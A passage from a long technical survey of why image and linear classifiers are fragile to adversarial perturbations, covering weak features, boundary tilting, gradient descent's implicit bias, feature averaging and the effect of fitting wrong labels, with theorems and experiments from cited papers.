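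Equal random noise on all inputs adds a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights, so it should favour the average of the weak features. A least-squares fit to the same problem confirms this. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to every input, which equals the variance the weak features already have, lowers the strong feature's weight from 0.33 to 0.12 and raises each weak feature's weight from 0.0021 to 0.0024. Robust accuracy at an attack limit of 0.06 falls from about 6% to about 0.5%. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, the same size as the attack, the weights hardly change.

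By contrast, training to minimise the worst-case squared error under the maximum norm sets all 10,000 weak weights to exactly zero and gives the strong feature a weight of 0.94. A unit of weight on a weak feature would raise the margin by 0.03 on average, but it would also let the attacker lower the margin by 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a feature helps a robust linear classifier only if its correlation with the label is at least ε.

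Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise is weak because noise with zero mean and zero covariance does not tend to move the score either way. Zero covariance means that the noise on one input has no linear relation to the noise on another. If the noise instead moved all the weak features together, up or down by 0.06 at random, the least-squares fit would give the strong feature a weight of 0.86 and each weak feature only 0.00015, and robust accuracy would be 95%. Random noise can thus replace an attack in training if it is aligned with the weights. In this problem the alignment is easy to guess, because all the weak features point the same way. In a photograph, the trainer would have to know which of thousands of pixels to raise and which to lower, and the search for a worst-case perturbation provides that information.

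*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows how rare the aligned perturbations are. It considers linear regression with normally distributed inputs and relaxes full robustness by letting the model ignore a fixed fraction of the possible perturbations. However small this fraction, the gap between ordinary performance and performance under the relaxed requirement vanishes as the number of inputs grows, while the gap for worst-case perturbations does not.

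Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the one trained on worst-case perturbations gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used standard training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the one trained on worst-case perturbations. Removing the weak features can therefore substitute for changing the training objective, at least in a linear model that distinguishes two digits. Later experiments test whether networks trained on photographs rely on features of this kind.

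Some of the weak correlations may not be real. In a sample of 10,000 examples, a pixel unrelated to the label will typically show a correlation of about 0.01 by chance. Training on the ordinary loss gives weight to such a pixel too. This weight doesn't improve accuracy on new images, but it adds to what an attacker can exploit.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin describe another way for a linear classifier to become fragile, which doesn't require useful weak features. The Euclidean distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Suppose the second input is 0 in every example. Classifiers with the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ then agree on every example, but the point (1, 0) is 1 unit from the first boundary and only about 0.1 from the second. The weight on x₂ tilts the boundary so that it runs close to the examples.

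The classifier can be fragile even when the data vary slightly in that direction. In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the weights towards the second direction, from 9° to 81°, changes the classifier's labels for only 0.2% of the examples but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical example. The classifier still tolerates random noise, because the noise seldom moves an input far in that one direction.

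Nothing in ordinary training favors tilting the boundary unless the tilt improves the fit. To illustrate this, Tanay and Griffin created 100 × 100 pixel images in which the left half was random static and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half, and it had no adversarial examples in any useful sense, because reaching the boundary meant turning the whole right half grey. This classifier had 10,000 inputs, the same as the number of weak features in the worked example, so neither linearity nor a large number of inputs is enough to make a classifier fragile.

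They then replaced 5% of the images with pure static, which no classifier can label better than by chance. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the boundary tilted by only about 3° from the plane halfway between the average images of the two classes. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image, including the static, and its boundary tilted by 87°. A barely visible perturbation was then enough to make it misclassify an image. On MNIST's 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty in steps raised the angle from about 4° to 83°. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate setting, so weakening the penalty past that point made the classifier both less robust and less accurate.

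In these experiments, robust alternatives exist and are at least as accurate. The middle version requires such alternatives, and the problem of the weak features has none. However, the fragility comes from the unpenalised objective, not from a preference of gradient descent. Adding a penalty on the weights does not always prevent it. When Tanay and Griffin whitened the MNIST images before training, rescaling them so that every direction had equal variance, the penalty no longer corresponded to distances between the original images. The classifier's error rate was 1.5%, better than without whitening, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip its answer. Numerical rounding had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified it enormously.

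### What gradient descent adds

The usual losses for linear models are convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The choice of optimiser matters mainly when many weight vectors fit equally well or when training stops early.

In the first case, a regression has more inputs than examples, so many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that worst-case training with a sufficiently small limit picks the one with the smallest dual norm. For a Euclidean limit, this is the shortest w. Gradient descent on the ordinary squared error reaches the same solution if it starts from zero. Each step adds a combination of the training examples' input vectors to w, so w never acquires a part at right angles to all of them, which would add length without improving the fit. Gradient descent therefore finds the exact fit with the least Euclidean sensitivity, which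 is the opposite of the middle version's claim. This solution offers much less protection under the maximum norm, where Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Stopping training early can favour fragile solutions. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely but overlaps between the two groups, since some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little but separates the groups completely. The best classifier uses both features and is robust. Gradient descent learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly, because the loss curves steeply in directions of high variance, which limits the step size. If one direction has 10,000 times the variance of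 another, the same relative progress in the second takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps. Haldar and colleagues proved such a result for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network.

This is the best support that linear models give to the middle version, since the optimum is robust and the optimiser stops before reaching it. In boundary tilting, by contrast, the problem was too much weight on low-variance directions. More training therefore moves the boundary away from the data if those directions separate the classes, but if they contain only sampling noise, it can tilt the boundary further towards them.

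### What linear models cannot show about networks

A linear model responds to a perturbation in the same way everywhere, so it cannot keep its output steady around each training example and still give different outputs at different examples. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with enough units can represent a function that does both. A loss of accuracy that is unavoidable for a linear classifier may therefore be avoidable for a network. However, the loss in the problem of the weak features is unavoidable for every classifier, because it comes from the data.

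Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless suspected that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, and a one-step attack based on that assumption works well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by computing where a network's response changes slope along a line. The original image and its adversarial counterpart lay in different linear pieces, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The slope at an image therefore helps find an attack, but it does not give the exact change in the network's output, whereas in a linear model it does.

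The equivalence with a weight penalty also fails. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with worst-case perturbations of 0.25 and obtained good results. When they instead penalized the absolute weights of the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network stayed above 5% error on the training set. Such a penalty overestimates what a perturbation can do because it treats each unit in a layer as if an attacker could push it to its limit separately.

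Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, shows more plainly that results from linear models may not carry over to neural networks. Each example is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a variance of 1, so no classifier can exceed 84.13% accuracy. Hayes trained a linear classifier on worst-case perturbations of up to 20, enough to move practically every example far into the other class's region. The classifier still reached 84.06% on clean inputs, because only the sign of its single weight affects the answer, and gradient descent kept that weight close to zero but positive most of the time. A network trained on CIFAR-10 did not show this ability to learn from examples that the perturbations had effectively mislabelled.

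## Theorems on which network gradient descent finds

In the linear models, gradient descent seldom caused the fragility. When many weight vectors fitted the data exactly, it found the one with the least Euclidean sensitivity. In a network with a single hidden layer, gradient descent can be the cause. Several theorems describe data for which a robust network exists but gradient descent ends at a fragile one, as in the middle version of the claim. Others describe a small change to the network or the labels that makes the same kind of training end at a robust network.

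### Margins in weight space

Most of these theorems concern a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Neuron j multiplies the inputs by its weights wⱼ, adds up the products and a constant bⱼ, called its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by a further weight vⱼ and adds these up. The total is its score, and the sign of the score is its answer:

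$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

As with a linear classifier, once every training example is correct, training can keep lowering the loss just by enlarging the weights. Doubling every weight and bias in this network multiplies its score by four but changes none of its answers, so its robustness depends only on the proportions between the weights. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains where these proportions end up. If gradient flow, the idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a loss low enough that every training example must be correct, it drives the proportions towards a stationary point of this problem:

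$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

The task is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Researchers call this maximising the margin in weight space. At a stationary point, no small permitted change to the weights improves the objective to first order, but Vardi notes that the point may not be the best solution, even among nearby weights.

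For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also give the largest distance between the examples and the boundary, because that distance is the score divided by the length of w. Gradient flow therefore ends at the maximum-margin classifier, which is the most robust linear classifier under the Euclidean norm. In a network, θ contains the weights and biases of both layers, and the length of θ is a poor measure of how steeply the score changes near an example.

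An example shows how much the two kinds of margin can differ. Each network has 10,000 inputs, and there are 50 training points, 25 in each class. Each point has length 100, and all are at right angles to one another. Any two are about 141 apart, so the best a classifier can do is keep its boundary about 71 from each. The three networks below all give every training point a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. The sum of squares includes the biases and is calculated with the scale divided between the two layers to make the sum as small as possible.

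| Network | Sum of squared weights | Smallest change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each class, pointing at the average of its 25 points | 0.2 | 14 |
| One neuron for each point, no biases | 1 | 20 |
| One neuron for each point, biases of −1 | 100 | 50 |

The most robust network has by far the largest sum. About half of it comes from the biases, and almost all the rest from the output weights vⱼ. The biases also make the network robust, because they keep each neuron switched off until the input has moved halfway towards that neuron's own point, so a small perturbation affects only one neuron. Without them, the other 49 neurons are exactly at their thresholds, and a small step towards the opposite class switches on 25 of them at once. A penalty on the squared weights would rank the three networks in the same order, although such a penalty made linear classifiers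 more robust.

The two networks with a neuron for each point come from an example in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, by Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir. The example uses as many points as the networks have inputs. With 10,000 points instead of 50, a change of length 2.8 is enough to flip the network without biases, but no change shorter than 50 flips the network with biases.

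### One perturbation that flips every training example

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that gradient flow ends at fragile networks on data of this kind. Their training set has m points in d dimensions, each of length √d and nearly at right angles to the others. A robust network exists with one negatively biased neuron for each point, and flipping any of its answers takes a change proportional to √d. Yet every stationary point of the margin problem is fragile. The attack uses a single vector, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, shrunk to a length of the order of √(d/m). Subtracting this vector from any positive example flips the network's answer, and so does adding it to any negative one.

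The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. In a neuron that counts towards the positive class, positive examples enter this sum with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign, and the signs are reversed in a neuron that counts towards the negative class. When the attacker starts from a positive example, the perturbation therefore never raises the input to positive-class neurons, and it raises the input to negative-class neurons. Some negative-class neurons may be switched off, so raising their input has no effect at first. But at a stationary point neither the biases nor the overlaps between examples are large enough to hold them far below their thresholds. Part of the perturbation brings them all up to threshold, and the rest makes them lower the score from exactly 1 to −1 or lower.

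This result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low loss. The attacker builds the perturbation from the training data alone, so it works against every network of this kind that gradient flow could reach on those data. Transfer between models was a reason in Davis's essay to doubt that careless optimisation causes adversarial examples, but here the optimiser's bias produces the transfer.

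The theorem applies only to small training sets. In d dimensions, the number of examples can be at most about d/(3m), where m is 1 plus the largest inner product between any two examples. In 10,000 dimensions, the limit is 3,333 examples if they are all exactly perpendicular, but only about a dozen if they are chosen at random, because random points are not quite perpendicular. A variant of the theorem limits only the number of examples with the smallest score, which is hard to know in advance.

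In experiments, the same perturbation worked far beyond this limit. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir trained networks on random points, using up to about 31,600 points for networks with 1,000 inputs. When they used more points than the theorem allows, at least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those. Networks with between 100 and 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. However, training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far past the usual stopping point. The labels were also random, so the networks could not predict them on new points and had no accuracy outside the training set for an attack to reduce.

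### Clustered data and new examples

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, by Spencer Frei and colleagues, studies a setting where the trained network is accurate on new examples, and the same implicit bias explains both its accuracy and its fragility. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all examples in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and the examples are scattered around them with normally distributed noise. The training set needs about k(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include every cluster. For 50 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, that is roughly 4,200 examples.

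Under these conditions, and with enough inputs, every stationary point of the margin problem classifies almost all new examples correctly, even when the network has far more weights than training examples. But adding a single vector, built from the cluster centres and of length on the order of √(d/k), flips the answer on almost all new examples. A network with one neuron for each cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

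A linear classifier helps to explain the fragility. Its weight vector is the sum of the positive clusters' centres minus the sum of the negative clusters' centres. It separates the classes accurately, but its score responds to movement towards any of the k centres, so an attacker can move an input a little in all k directions and the effects add up. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU networks have the same sensitivity even though they are not linear. In the robust network, only one neuron is active near any typical example, so only one direction affects the output there.

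They also compare the network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are compact, this rule is accurate on the same data, and flipping its answers takes a change proportional to √d. The rule has no term for robustness and uses no attacked examples. The training set therefore contained enough information for robust classification, and the fragility came from how the network fitted it. This strongly supports the middle version, but only for data of this kind.

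### Feature averaging

Proving that every stationary point is fragile does not reveal what the trained network looks like. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked this out by following gradient descent step by step, for exactly perpendicular clusters and fixed output weights. Almost every neuron could in principle specialise in one cluster. Instead, all the neurons that count towards the positive class end up pointing at the average of the positive centres μⱼ, and all the others at the average of the negative centres. Apart from a scale factor, the network becomes

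$$f(x)=\max\Big(0,\sum_{j\in\text{positive}}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\max\Big(0,\sum_{j\in\text{negative}}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)$$

This is the first network in the table, for data with 50 clusters in 10,000 dimensions and centres of length 100. The input starts at the centre of a positive cluster, and the network is scaled so that its positive part outputs 1 there and its negative part outputs 0. The attacker moves the input slightly away from all 25 positive centres and towards all 25 negative ones. After a shift of about 14, both parts output 0.5, so the score is zero, even though the nearest negative centre is about 141 from the starting point.

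Each of these training examples was a cluster centre plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every input. In this example the noise has a length of about 100, about seven times that of the worst-case perturbation. Yet it typically changes the input to the active part by only about 0.05, because it rarely lines up with the averaged centres. So the network tolerates large random noise, as it must to fit the examples, and the noise does not stop gradient descent from averaging the centres. If this averaging causes fragility, the popular explanation that training never exposes the network to noise is mistaken.

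Li and colleagues start from very small weights, and the averaging begins in the first steps. After one step, every positive example switches on every neuron of the positive class. From then on, each of these neurons moves towards all the positive centres at once. The scores of the training examples also stay nearly equal, so each cluster contributes about equally and nothing causes a neuron to specialise in one cluster. The theorem covers a finite range of training times, whereas the results about stationary points describe a limit that gradient flow approaches very slowly.

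In simulations with ten clusters and 3,072 inputs, increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not remove the averaging, but a larger step size or larger starting weights disrupted it. Gradient descent therefore does not produce the averaging in every run.

### Labels for each cluster

Li and colleagues propose keeping the same inputs and optimiser but labelling each example with its cluster instead of "positive" or "negative". A network with a separate group of neurons for each cluster learns to predict these labels. To classify an example as positive or negative, it adds up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones. Li and colleagues prove that each group of neurons then points at the centre of its cluster, and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of up to √d/10. In the example with 50 clusters, this bound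 is 10, less than the 14 that averaging allows. The proof establishes an advantage only when there are more than about 100 clusters, although the actual network should withstand larger perturbations than the proof guarantees.

A network can fit the finer cluster labels and still be fragile. Li and colleagues construct one by adding the sum of the whole class's centres to each neuron's own centre. It predicts the cluster labels almost perfectly but is about as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent finds the robust solution here, so the same implicit bias that harms robustness when training uses two labels improves it when training uses fifty.

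To look for averaging in image networks, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new part. With two labels, the new part's neurons aligned about equally with the average internal response to each of the five classes in their group, while with ten labels, each group of neurons aligned mainly with one class. These are averages of internal responses, not pixels, so the alignment alone does not establish how small a change to the image an attacker would need.

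A second experiment measured robustness directly. Li and colleagues trained 18-layer networks from scratch to distinguish the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes and to distinguish odd from even digits in MNIST. On both tasks, networks trained with all ten labels and then used for binary classification had higher robust accuracy than networks trained with two labels, under both Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks.

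Finer labels improve robustness on real images but do not come close to removing the fragility. The standard network on RobustBench also learned from all ten CIFAR-10 labels, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%. Feature averaging could still explain this if each class contains many unlabeled clusters, such as cats seen from different angles, and the network averages those. Li and colleagues similarly conjecture that real networks combine many local, meaningful features into one fragile feature, but their experiments do not test this.

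### A different kind of neuron

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the neuron. Where a ReLU neuron without a bias outputs max(0, w·x), theirs outputs

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary neuron. For larger p and inputs of length 1, the output is the ordinary output times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and w. If a neuron points straight at a cluster centre, that cosine is 1 at the centre, so the output there is unchanged. A neuron that points at the average of 25 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them, so with p = 3 its output falls to 4% of the ordinary value.

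This changes the direction in which neurons turn early in training. When the starting weights are small, neurons first rotate while staying short, and only later grow. Every example of its class that activates an ordinary neuron pulls on it equally, which draws it towards the average. With p = 3, the nearest centre pulls hardest, so neurons that start slightly closer to one cluster tend to turn towards it. Min and Vidal prove part of this for a training set containing only the cluster centres. They show that a positive neuron close to the average direction moves closer to it when p = 1 and away from it when p is 3 or more.

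If p is at least 2, a network whose neurons point at separate centres withstands changes up to about half the distance between clusters. For centres of length 100, that is about 71, compared with 14 for the averaging network. No classifier could do better for all clusters at once. In 2024 Min and Vidal conjectured, based on simulations, that gradient flow reaches this network. In 2025 they proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that gradient flow converges to a robust classifier when the cluster centres are perpendicular and of equal length.

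Min and Vidal's changed neurons also helped on real data. When they trained small networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, robust accuracy rose with p and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. They found a similar pattern on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, after grouping its classes into ten and using a pretrained network to extract features. The theory explains these gains only in part, because on MNIST the neurons did not learn individual digits and the starting weights were not small. However, the internal responses to different digits did vary in more independent ways when p was larger.

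Neither the cluster labels nor the changed neurons require a robust objective, random noise or attacked examples, so an objective that does not reward robustness need not lead to a fragile network. In these settings, the fragility comes from combining gradient descent with ReLU neurons and coarse labels. This is a narrower claim than the middle version makes about the optimiser.

### Training on the worst-case loss

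Changing the objective can also prevent averaging. In their simulation with ten clusters, Li and colleagues trained the network on worst-case perturbations. The best results came from a perturbation size of 40, about half the distance between the cluster centres. At that size, the neurons tended to separate the clusters, but less cleanly than in the network trained on cluster labels, which was also slightly more robust. This supports the strong version for the simplest case, in which the designer knows the structure of the data and can choose a suitable perturbation size.

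*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The model receives a set of labelled examples as input and uses them to classify a new one. For each set, it in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier. As in the linear models, the worst-case loss subtracts a multiple of the length of those weights from the margin. This loss is also convex when training adjusts only the last layer. Gradient flow can then approach the best possible robust performance as the training data grow, provided the trained weights stay within a fixed bound.

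### Directions in which the data do not vary

Gradient descent can also leave a network fragile because it never changes some of the weights. As in linear regression, each step only adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's weight vector. If all the inputs lie in a small subspace, for example because 9,900 of the 10,000 values are always zero, no step changes the part of the weight vector outside that subspace. The regression had no such part because it started from zero, but a ReLU network usually starts from random weights, so its random sensitivity to the unused directions remains after training.

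*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies this case with a common choice of starting weights, training only the first layer. It proves that small perturbations at right angles to the data can flip the trained network's answers. A rough calculation shows why. If about half the neurons are active at an example, the starting weights left over after training give the score a slope of about 0.7 in the most sensitive unused direction, so a change of about 1.4 cancels a score of 1, however long the inputs are. The effect originates before training, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights are already fragile.

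Smaller starting weights reduce the leftover sensitivity. A penalty on the weights also reduces it, by shrinking leftover weights that the network doesn't need to fit the data. This source of fragility fits the image of a hasty programmer better than feature averaging does, because the fragile part of the network is unfinished. A weight penalty can remove this source while favouring feature averaging, because neurons that average features have small weights.

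### Slow progress towards a robust boundary

Even when gradient descent converges to the most robust solution, it may take too long to get there. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analyse a network with two ReLU neurons and one input, trained on two points, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive one. The most robust boundary is at 0, midway between them. Gradient flow converges to it once both points are classified correctly. Ordinary gradient descent does too, but for almost every starting position the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

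The reason lies in the formula for the boundary. With weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, its position is

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator keeps growing, but more slowly with each step, because the updates shrink as the loss falls. After t steps it is roughly the logarithm of t times the step size. In the paper's simulations, 2,368 of 10,000 random starts led to successful training, and the numerator ended at 1 or more in over 10% of those. With a numerator of 1, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the centre requires a denominator of 100, which takes around 10⁴³ steps or more.

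Training can also make this network less robust before making it more robust. The usual initialization sets both biases to zero, which puts the boundary exactly at 0 if the weights have the right signs. If the initial weights have unequal sizes, the boundary moves away from 0 early in training and then returns at the logarithmic rate.

Smorodinsky and colleagues describe the rate as prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to do no better. For their own network, however, the slow rate makes little practical difference. With a numerator of 1 and their step size of 0.05, the boundary is less than 0.1 from the centre after a million steps, so the network keeps more than 90% of the best possible margin. The network also has only a single input, so an attacker cannot combine thousands of small changes. Still, the theorem shows that a result about where gradient flow ends may poorly describe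 a network trained for a realistic time, and this applies equally to the theorems that predict fragile networks.

### From perpendicular clusters to photographs

Most of the networks in these proofs have two layers, and the data are artificial. The theorem about margins in weight space covers some deeper networks, but Vardi points out that it does not cover residual networks, which have extra connections that carry signals past some layers. Residual networks are a standard design for classifying images, and Li and colleagues used one in their experiments.

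Taken literally, the conditions on the data are also very demanding. For clusters with a noise of 1 on every input, the condition in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* requires about 1.4 million inputs to allow even two clusters. Li and colleagues assume that the number of inputs grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. These conditions make the proofs possible, but the effect may extend beyond them. The simulations found averaging with only 3,072 inputs, although no theorem guarantees it there.

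A more serious difficulty is that the predicted perturbations are too large. If k clusters have perpendicular centres of equal length, the shift that flips an averaging network's output is about 1/√k of that length. This is 32% for ten clusters and 14% for 50, and neither shift is close to imperceptible. To bring the shift down to 1%, a network would have to average 10,000 perpendicular clusters, far more than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Either image networks combine a very large number of unlabelled features, or feature averaging explains only part of their fragility.

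## What happens when training fits wrong labels exactly

The theorems about clustered data assume that every training label is correct. Real datasets contain wrong labels, and a large network that trains for long enough fits those too. This is fitting noise in the most literal sense, and Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) suggested in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that it might explain adversarial examples.

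### A small error with a large neighbourhood

A network that fits a wrong label misclassifies that image and probably images very close to it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) describes the mildest possible case, a classifier that is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. Its clean accuracy is perfect, because a new image almost never coincides with a training image. But an attacker can make it misclassify any image close enough to be perturbed into a mislabelled one.

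In high dimension, even a large region of error may barely affect clean accuracy. Suppose the network is wrong everywhere within a distance of 99 from the mislabelled point, and an attacker can move an input by 1. The attacker can then cause an error on any input in a ball of radius 100 around that point. On a line, the region of error would make up 99% of that ball. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it makes up only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. If inputs were spread evenly through the ball, the network would classify nearly all of them correctly until an attacker moved them.

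Mikhail Belkin's survey *Fit without fear* (2021) compares a model that fits wrong labels exactly to raisin bread, with the raisins as the small regions of error around mislabelled points. With enough data, every point is close to one of these regions, yet together they occupy a negligible share of the volume. This is consistent with how networks usually tolerate random noise, which rarely lands in such a region, but fail under attacks that search for one.

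In practice, fitting wrong labels usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, an outcome that *Deep lifts* (2026) calls tempered overfitting. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on harmless fitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples.

### Two theorems about exact fitting

Whether many test points lie near a mislabelled one depends on how the data are spread. Sanyal and colleagues assume that a share c of the data falls inside k balls of radius ρ. Each ball contains inputs of one class only and receives at least a share p of the data. Every training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Suppose the number of training examples n satisfies

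$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\eta\,p}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels is vulnerable to perturbations of size 2ρ on at least a fraction c of inputs.

The proof only has to show that each ball probably receives a mislabelled example, because any other input in the same ball is at most 2ρ away from that example. For instance, if 100 balls each hold 0.9% of the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 84,000 examples are enough to make 90% of inputs vulnerable with 95% probability.

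Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, doubt that real images fall into such balls, since pictures from different classes of CIFAR-10 are not much further apart than pictures from the same class. Their own theorem needs no such assumption. Choose any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

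$$n \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training labels is vulnerable on at least a share μ/4 of inputs to perturbations of size ρ. The factor of a quarter comes from two halvings. With two classes, the proof keeps only the more common one in the region, and then only the balls that contain enough data to receive a mislabelled example.

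Both theorems apply to any method that fits the labels exactly, not just gradient descent, so in these conditions requiring a perfect fit causes the fragility. A robust classifier may exist, but it cannot fit every training label, so minimising the training loss to zero rules it out.

The same problem arises when the labels are numbers. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) takes 80 noisy measurements of a smooth curve over an interval of length 4 and fits them in several ways. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions, first without an attack and then with one that can shift the input by up to 0.05.

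| Method | How closely it fits the measurements | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | No requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Smoothing, adjusted at the measured points | Within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Smoothing, adjusted at the measured points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing with sharp spikes at the measured points | Exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
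| Network with the smallest weights that fit | Exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Without an attack, the spiked curve is nearly as accurate as the smooth one, but under attack its error is about five times as large. The measurements are on average 0.05 apart, so the attacker can usually reach one of the spikes. Peng and Yang also prove that more data can make an exact fit less robust, because it adds noisy points that the curve must pass through. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly finds that fitting noise can make the worst-case error grow very large even when the true function is robust.

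### Why the theorems do not reach photographs

Covering the space of all possible images takes an enormous number of balls, N. For MNIST, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that their theorem needs 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples at a perturbation size of 0.2, yet label noise visibly harms robustness with 50,000. Real digits occupy only a small part of that space, which reduces the number. But Paleka and Sanyal calculate that this alone cannot explain the measurements on CIFAR-10, because the data would have to vary in fewer than two dimensions.

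A better proof would not close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where random points are far apart. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points can fit 1.01ᵈ examples in d dimensions and still be robust on almost all new inputs. For d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples.

Peng and Yang conclude that networks which nearly fit their training data cannot reach the best possible robustness. Their theorem assumes that the data fill the whole input space. For n examples with d input values each, the harm becomes serious only when the perturbation size approaches n^(−1/d), roughly the distance between neighbouring examples. With 50,000 examples and values between 0 and 1, this distance is 0.00002 for one input value but 0.996 for a picture with 3,072 values, which is large enough for an attacker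 to replace the whole picture.

The way a network fits a wrong label must therefore matter. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the region of error around such a label may be shaped like a T, narrow where the data lie and wide just outside. Many correctly classified inputs would then be only a small step from the wide part. They prove that such classifiers can be fragile with few examples, on data that other classifiers fit robustly.

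To look for this shape, they trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. The points varied widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Within the plane of the data, only inputs near a mislabelled point were vulnerable. But a step of 0.04 in the direction of least variation could flip the network's prediction almost anywhere. Boundary tilting gives linear classifiers the same weakness. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer become fragile with far fewer examples than their general theorem requires.

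### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the effect on an artificial problem. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 copies with random pixel noise, and flipped some of the labels. With little noise, the copies were too similar for the network to memorise the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With intermediate noise, the network began to fit the wrong labels, and its error under attack rose rapidly while its ordinary test error stayed very low. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as the theorem predicts.

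Paleka and Sanyal then gave random labels to part of the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets and trained one network design on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. In each case, error under attack rose much faster than ordinary error as they added more label noise. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, they found that 80% of test images fail at a perturbation size of about 0.004 with 10% label noise and 0.001 with 70%, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger size is roughly one of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. At the usual limit of 8/255, the standard network on RobustBench already has no robust accuracy, so additional label noise can make a difference only at smaller sizes.

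### Adversarial squares

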